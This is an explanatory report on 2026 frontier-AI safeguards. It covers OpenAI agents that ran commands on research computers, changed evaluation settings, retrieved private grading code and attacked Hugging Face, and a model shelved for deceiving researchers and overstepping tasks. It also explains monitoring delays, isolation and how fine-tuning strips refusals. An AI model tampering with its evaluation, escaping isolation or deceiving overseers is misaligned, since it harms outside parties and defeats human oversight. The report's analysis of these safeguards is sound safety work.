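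Five of the agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026).

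Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it applied to customers at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company was better protected against its customers' agents than against its own. Capability tests often have to run without safeguards, which makes it much more important to isolate the test environment.

Similar incidents can happen during outside testing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the office of US Representative Ted Lieu, reports that a model Meta was developing hacked a third party's system. An independent testing company had misconfigured its environment, which gave the model access to the internet.

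#### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused some training for two weeks, which gave it time to strengthen these systems. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not specifically a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had made them more urgent.

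OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It designed the network so that breaking out of one program should not give an agent access to the internet or other internal systems. It also extended its monitoring, which had missed some training and other work in which models used tools. Like the classifiers around Astra, this monitoring starts with a check that uses little compute and examines suspicious cases more thoroughly.

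OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system identifies suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent might therefore continue for up to an hour, long enough to do considerable damage if its isolation has also failed. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

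For Astra, OpenAI also encrypted the saved copies of the model's weights and introduced an alignment test that the model had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI therefore had to make a safety decision before internal use as well as before public release.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack by giving it very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test around a known incident, and Astra might behave differently in a situation its developers did not anticipate.

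### Who decides and who checks

The developer's leaders make the final decision at almost every stage, usually on the advice of internal staff such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. These people know the most about the model, but they also work for a company that earns money by releasing it.

Government institutes such as Britain's AISI and the American CAISI test models and safeguards before release, mainly by agreement with the companies. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to help the testers. The institutes can tell a company that its safeguards are weak, but the agreements alone do not let them stop a release. The American government can use other powers, as it did with export controls in June.

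In autumn 2026, both companies also let outside evaluators work in-house. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

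Embedded evaluators can examine evidence that a system card leaves out, and can see how a company reaches a decision as well as how it later explains it. This should make it harder to hide a bad test result. Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation and cannot order either company to change what it does. A bank does not choose its examiners and cannot end the arrangement, and its regulator can order changes.

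### Models held back

Companies have sometimes decided against releasing a model, which is the clearest evidence that release decisions are more than a formality. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks.

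OpenAI cancelled the release because of how the model itself behaved, so stronger classifiers to block criminals would not have solved the problem. The company gave up a model that it expected to be a major improvement, but the setback was brief, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic went further at the end of November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the training delay. He considered six weeks substantial because leading American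 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

How much this reduces the danger is less clear. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company's delay does little to slow the others, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research. The pause on general release addresses misuse more directly because it keeps new abilities from most attackers while Anthropic improves the filters, although Anthropic also decides when the filters have improved enough.

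*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay while facing growing criticism from people concerned about AI safety. Its shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to be very costly.

### How much a head start is worth

Defenders benefit from early access only if they can fix flaws before attackers find them. Suppose attackers get an equally capable model *T* weeks after defenders do, and it takes *d* weeks from finding a flaw to installing the patch. Defenders can then fix only the flaws they find in the first *T* − *d* weeks before attackers get the model. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If checking and reporting it takes another week and users take four more to install the patch, *d* is 7.

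| Attackers catch up after | Flaws closed in time |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | None |
| 12 weeks | Those found in the first 5 weeks |
| 26 weeks | Those found in the first 19 weeks |

The figures of one week for checking and four for installation are invented, and some systems go unpatched for years. But the calculation explains why Anthropic planned to shift its help from finding flaws to repairing them. Cutting *d* from seven weeks to four gives defenders as much extra time as delaying every attacker by three weeks, and defenders have more control over *d* than over when attackers are ready.

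In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models similar to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On 26 June, 80 days after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one benchmark, ExploitBench, while using about a third as many output tokens. Defenders kept their advantage because OpenAI released Sol with safeguards. They would lose it if another company released an equally capable model without safeguards, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can control when that happens.

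The advantage also goes to a small group. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, or at most one in a thousand. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the first partners, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

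Starting with these companies is defensible, because a repair to Windows or Chrome protects everyone who installs it. Such repairs do less for a hospital or small business that runs its own old software, and a country with no approved organisations has to rely on foreign ones. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 in August through security companies and offered open-source developers $35 million in usage credits. Each expansion of access protects more software but also creates more accounts that an attacker could steal.

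The case for giving defenders access first is strong for cyberattacks, because they can use the model to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. It is weaker for biological weapons. Vetted biologists with early access might speed up work on vaccines and treatments, but they can't remove people's vulnerability to disease in the few months before other developers catch up.

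## Fine-tuning, open weights and stolen weights

Staged release works only while the developer controls who can run a model and with which restrictions. The developer loses some or all of that control when other people can change the weights. How much it loses depends on whether they fine-tune the model through the developer's service, download published weights, or steal unpublished ones.

In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of its model on them. The customer never receives the weights, so the developer can inspect the examples, test the new version and run its usual classifiers around it. With open weights, people train the model on their own machines, without the developer's classifiers. A thief can do the same with stolen weights, but may be the only outsider with a copy, and the developer may not know about the theft.

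| Safeguard | Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Open weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weaker after some kinds of training, but the developer can test and repair the new version | Users can remove it | The thief can remove it |
| Classifiers | Remain | Users can leave them out | Lost |
| Identity checks and account bans | Remain | Lost | Lost |
| Patching or withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible for copies already downloaded | Impossible for the stolen copy |
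| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining | Remains until someone teaches the model that knowledge | Same | Same |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

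### Why further training undoes refusals

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous abilities in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who described what fine-tuning usually adds as a "wrapper" around the model's existing abilities, and further training can remove this wrapper.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data are harmless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. In simplified form, the developer's training reduces *L*(help) + *L*(refuse), where the second term penalises the model for answering dangerous requests. A customer's later training reduces only *L*(new), the loss on the customer's examples. That loss doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse, so refusals can fade as a side effect. If every example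 shows the model doing what the user asked, the training may also make it more compliant in general.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples could suppress its refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken them too. Some research on these attacks used the developers' own fine-tuning services, so it did not require the weights.

Newer models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth, because a model that agrees to everything but knows little is not very dangerous. For every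 model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

A Llama 3 model with eight billion weights scored 0.35 on average after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberately harmful tampering. Larger size did not appear to protect a model's refusals in a preliminary test, in which a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93. Even these models are small compared with the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

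#### Fine-tuning through a company's service

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can screen the customer's data, add safety examples during training, and repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during and after fine-tuning only work if the company controls the process, so they do not help with open weights.

Screening the data is the weakest of these measures. Researchers have built training sets that pass a company's moderation and still make the model behave harmfully. In 2025, Davies and colleagues argued that any defence that examines data points one at a time has fundamental limits, for much the same reason that a filter on single messages misses an attack split into harmless parts. A developer therefore has to assume that some customers will weaken the model's refusals, and rely on classifiers, monitoring and account bans, which still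 apply. The developer can also choose not to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so testing those refusals reveals little about the model's risks. Before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the larger model to be harmful.

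They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero while its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one at biology, with access to a web browser, and the other at hacking exercises.

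They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its High threshold, and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

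Fine-tuning barely helped with hacking. The fine-tuned model scored below o3, and without hints none of the models completed any of the simulated networks. Most of the fine-tuned model's failures came from general problems such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which extra training in cybersecurity did not fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but would probably be noticed doing so against a live system.

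According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. The company released gpt-oss partly on this evidence.

The design is much more informative than a count of refusals, because it measures what a well-funded attacker could get from the weights. The conclusion about biology is less reassuring than the one about hacking, because OpenAI was by then already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so matching o3 did not leave an obviously large margin. The training data were also limited, and Wallace and colleagues accept that someone could make the model more capable by restoring the documents OpenAI had removed from pretraining. Attackers can also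 apply the training methods and tools of 2026 or 2027 to weights published in 2025.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Does one more open model add much risk?

Part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was that similar models were already available. It compared a harmfully fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models that had not had the same training, which would probably have raised their scores. The comparison therefore exaggerates any lead gpt-oss had, which makes the claim of a small marginal risk more believable. However, even before the harmful fine-tuning, gpt-oss was significantly better than all three competitors on TroubleshootingBench, which tests practical laboratory skill.

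The argument works only if the models being compared are available in the same way. OpenAI used o3 as a rough guide to what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model. But a company can repair a closed model's safeguards and ban people who attack it. Even if an open-weight model is no more capable than a closed one, publishing its weights lets attackers use those capabilities without being monitored, which they could not do before.

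Test scores also leave out things that affect how useful a model is to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it invents facts. Many more people could use a model that scores the same as other models on a benchmark but runs on cheaper hardware.

Even with a fair comparison, small increases add up, as in other marginal-risk arguments. If each of ten releases were 5% more capable than the best open model before it, by some suitable measure, the tenth would be 63% more capable than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually bring open models to High or Critical levels.

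The argument is strong for a developer whose model is clearly less capable than one already widely downloaded. Withholding such a model would protect almost nobody and would hinder researchers who need weights to study how models work. The argument is weakest for the developer that publishes the most capable open model so far, because that release has the greatest effect on what attackers can do.

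### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Removing a model's refusals will not reveal information the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. A keyword filter first flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In some versions, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

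The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training (a step is one update to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier defences, which developers apply after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a harmful subject. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

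This is the best result so far for a defence that remains when someone has the weights, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The experiment shows that filtering makes relearning much slower, but not what an attacker with a hundred times the budget could achieve. Also, the test questions covered factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

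OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had the full amount. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn a subject from half of a very large collection. They suggest that a filter works only if it removes nearly everything on a subject.

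#### Later work on filtering

Later studies have tried to make relearning even harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and trained the model against the unwanted subject at intervals during pretraining. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. In a model with one billion weights, restoring the knowledge took an attacker more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone.

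Developers of frontier models need to know whether such results hold in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites encouraging evidence from Rathi and Radford, who found that the larger the model, the more filtering reduced its ability in the unwanted subject. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, more than 1,500 times as many.

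The protein study examines the same question for models trained on biological sequences. Developers of these models already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2's developers trained their DNA model without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the open version's training data.

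Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data works for whole fields of science or engineering, but poorly for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking may be especially difficult to filter out, because finding and repairing software flaws requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. Filters also miss some harmful text and remove some harmless text. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, but rejecting whole documents can discard a lot of good text because of a few unwanted passages. Models have also sometimes acquired knowledge that their training data seemed not to contain.

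#### When the user supplies the knowledge

A filtered model can still use information from a prompt or a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped this. But when the researchers combined supplied text with harmful fine-tuning, every defence they tried failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

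How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool, so the model probably offers little uplift. That is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, in which someone has to find many sources, judge which are right and fit them together. A model that knows nothing about a subject may do this badly, just as outsiders search a field less well than its experts do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

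For closed models, the weakness could be useful. A company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of restricted knowledge only when a vetted biologist is using it. Someone who stole the weights would not get the database.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, so that it would give wrong answers. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the test, perhaps because the false documents still taught it how people write about the subject.

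### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers accept that the model will learn dangerous things and try to make its safeguards hard to remove. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. This resembles adversarial training against jailbreaks, except that the simulated attacker changes the model instead of the prompt.

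Developers of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. Casper and colleagues found that even the best methods last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. A method's inventors may test it with one kind of attack and one set of choices, while an attacker can keep changing both.

Hossain and colleagues tested seven such methods on three models and found none that withstood a full-strength attack while keeping the model useful. A published version of Llama 3 protected by one of them, TAR, was somewhat harder to corrupt, but its score on the general knowledge test had fallen from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

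The methods did better when the attack was weak. With careful tuning, one called Booster cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score after a mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the strong attack, no version of the two methods tested this way kept the score below 0.82. Tamper resistance may therefore help against accidental damage, or against people who give up after one attempt.

Resistance measured in fine-tuning steps seems unlikely ever to stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If relearning a filtered subject cost, hypothetically, $100, a twentyfold increase would bring it to $2,000, well within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allowed a novice in their example safety case. Larger models would cost more to fine-tune, and attackers might find it harder to get suitable training data than to pay for computing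 time, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle the data would be.

Some developers may prefer to withhold part of the model by publishing some of its layers and running the rest on their own servers, or to tie the model to particular secure hardware. Neither is a true open-weight release, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption that lets people use a model without reading its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights.

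### How far behind the strongest open models are

The most capable open-weight models of 2026 mostly come from Chinese companies. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested several of them, focusing mainly on cyberattacks.

| Model and developer | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | CAISI | About 8 months behind the frontier in general ability |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Similar on cyber tests to closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier |
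| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Probably the best open model at cyber tasks when released, but weaker than Opus 4.8 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | AISI and CAISI | Significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tests |

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag of leading open-weight models behind the frontier in cyber capabilities had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen during most of 2025. CAISI nevertheless found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest American closed models.

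These findings are consistent because closed models improved so quickly. Mythos 5, for example, could usually complete the Firefox exploits that Opus 4.8 rarely managed. An open model could therefore be only a few months behind and still be unable to do most of what made the newest closed models alarming. But it may soon gain those abilities. If open models continued to trail by four to seven months, one would match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills between January and April 2027. This is a simple extrapolation, and a jump as large as Astra's may take longer to copy.

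Testers may have little time to assess a model before its weights are published, as happened with Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model outperformed GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench. The model also helped with exploits and offensive operations, and its safeguards did not interfere. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed.

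Few people can run a model of that size at home. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, about as much as 20 Nvidia H200 chips have. But a criminal group could rent those chips or use a company that hosts the model with fewer checks.

There is less public evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test in which SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Better refusals would have stopped someone who could only prompt the model, though a skilled attacker could have trained them away.

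The Decoder reports that AISI concluded from its own figures that a shrinking gap also shortens the head start closed developers can give defenders. It also reports that the open models were much cheaper to run.

### Stolen weights

Attackers can steal a model's weights even if the developer never publishes them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' policies and found measures to secure the weights in all of them except that of Naver, a South Korean company. Many of the policies call for stronger security as models become more dangerous, because better-equipped attackers will then want the weights.

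According to its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic kept the model under its existing ASL-3 security. The company was still developing protections against the threat described earlier, that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards.

Anthropic also judged that the risk of such access was no higher than for other models on the market. That is reassuring about how its security compares with competitors', but much less reassuring about the consequences of a theft. If two models are equally likely to be stolen, the expected harm is greater for the more capable one, and Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained.

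A thief who stole a helpful-only version would not need to remove refusals, so every stored copy of such a version needs at least as much protection as the model that customers use. Encrypting saved weights, as OpenAI did for Astra, and limiting which employees can access them both reduce the number of places where a thief could get a usable copy.

Theft differs from open release mainly in who benefits. Publishing weights gives them to everyone, including defenders and researchers, while a state that steals them will probably keep them secret. Its advantage would shrink as open models caught up, which would take several months based on AISI's figures for cyber ability. During that time, the state could look for flaws that defenders had not yet fixed.
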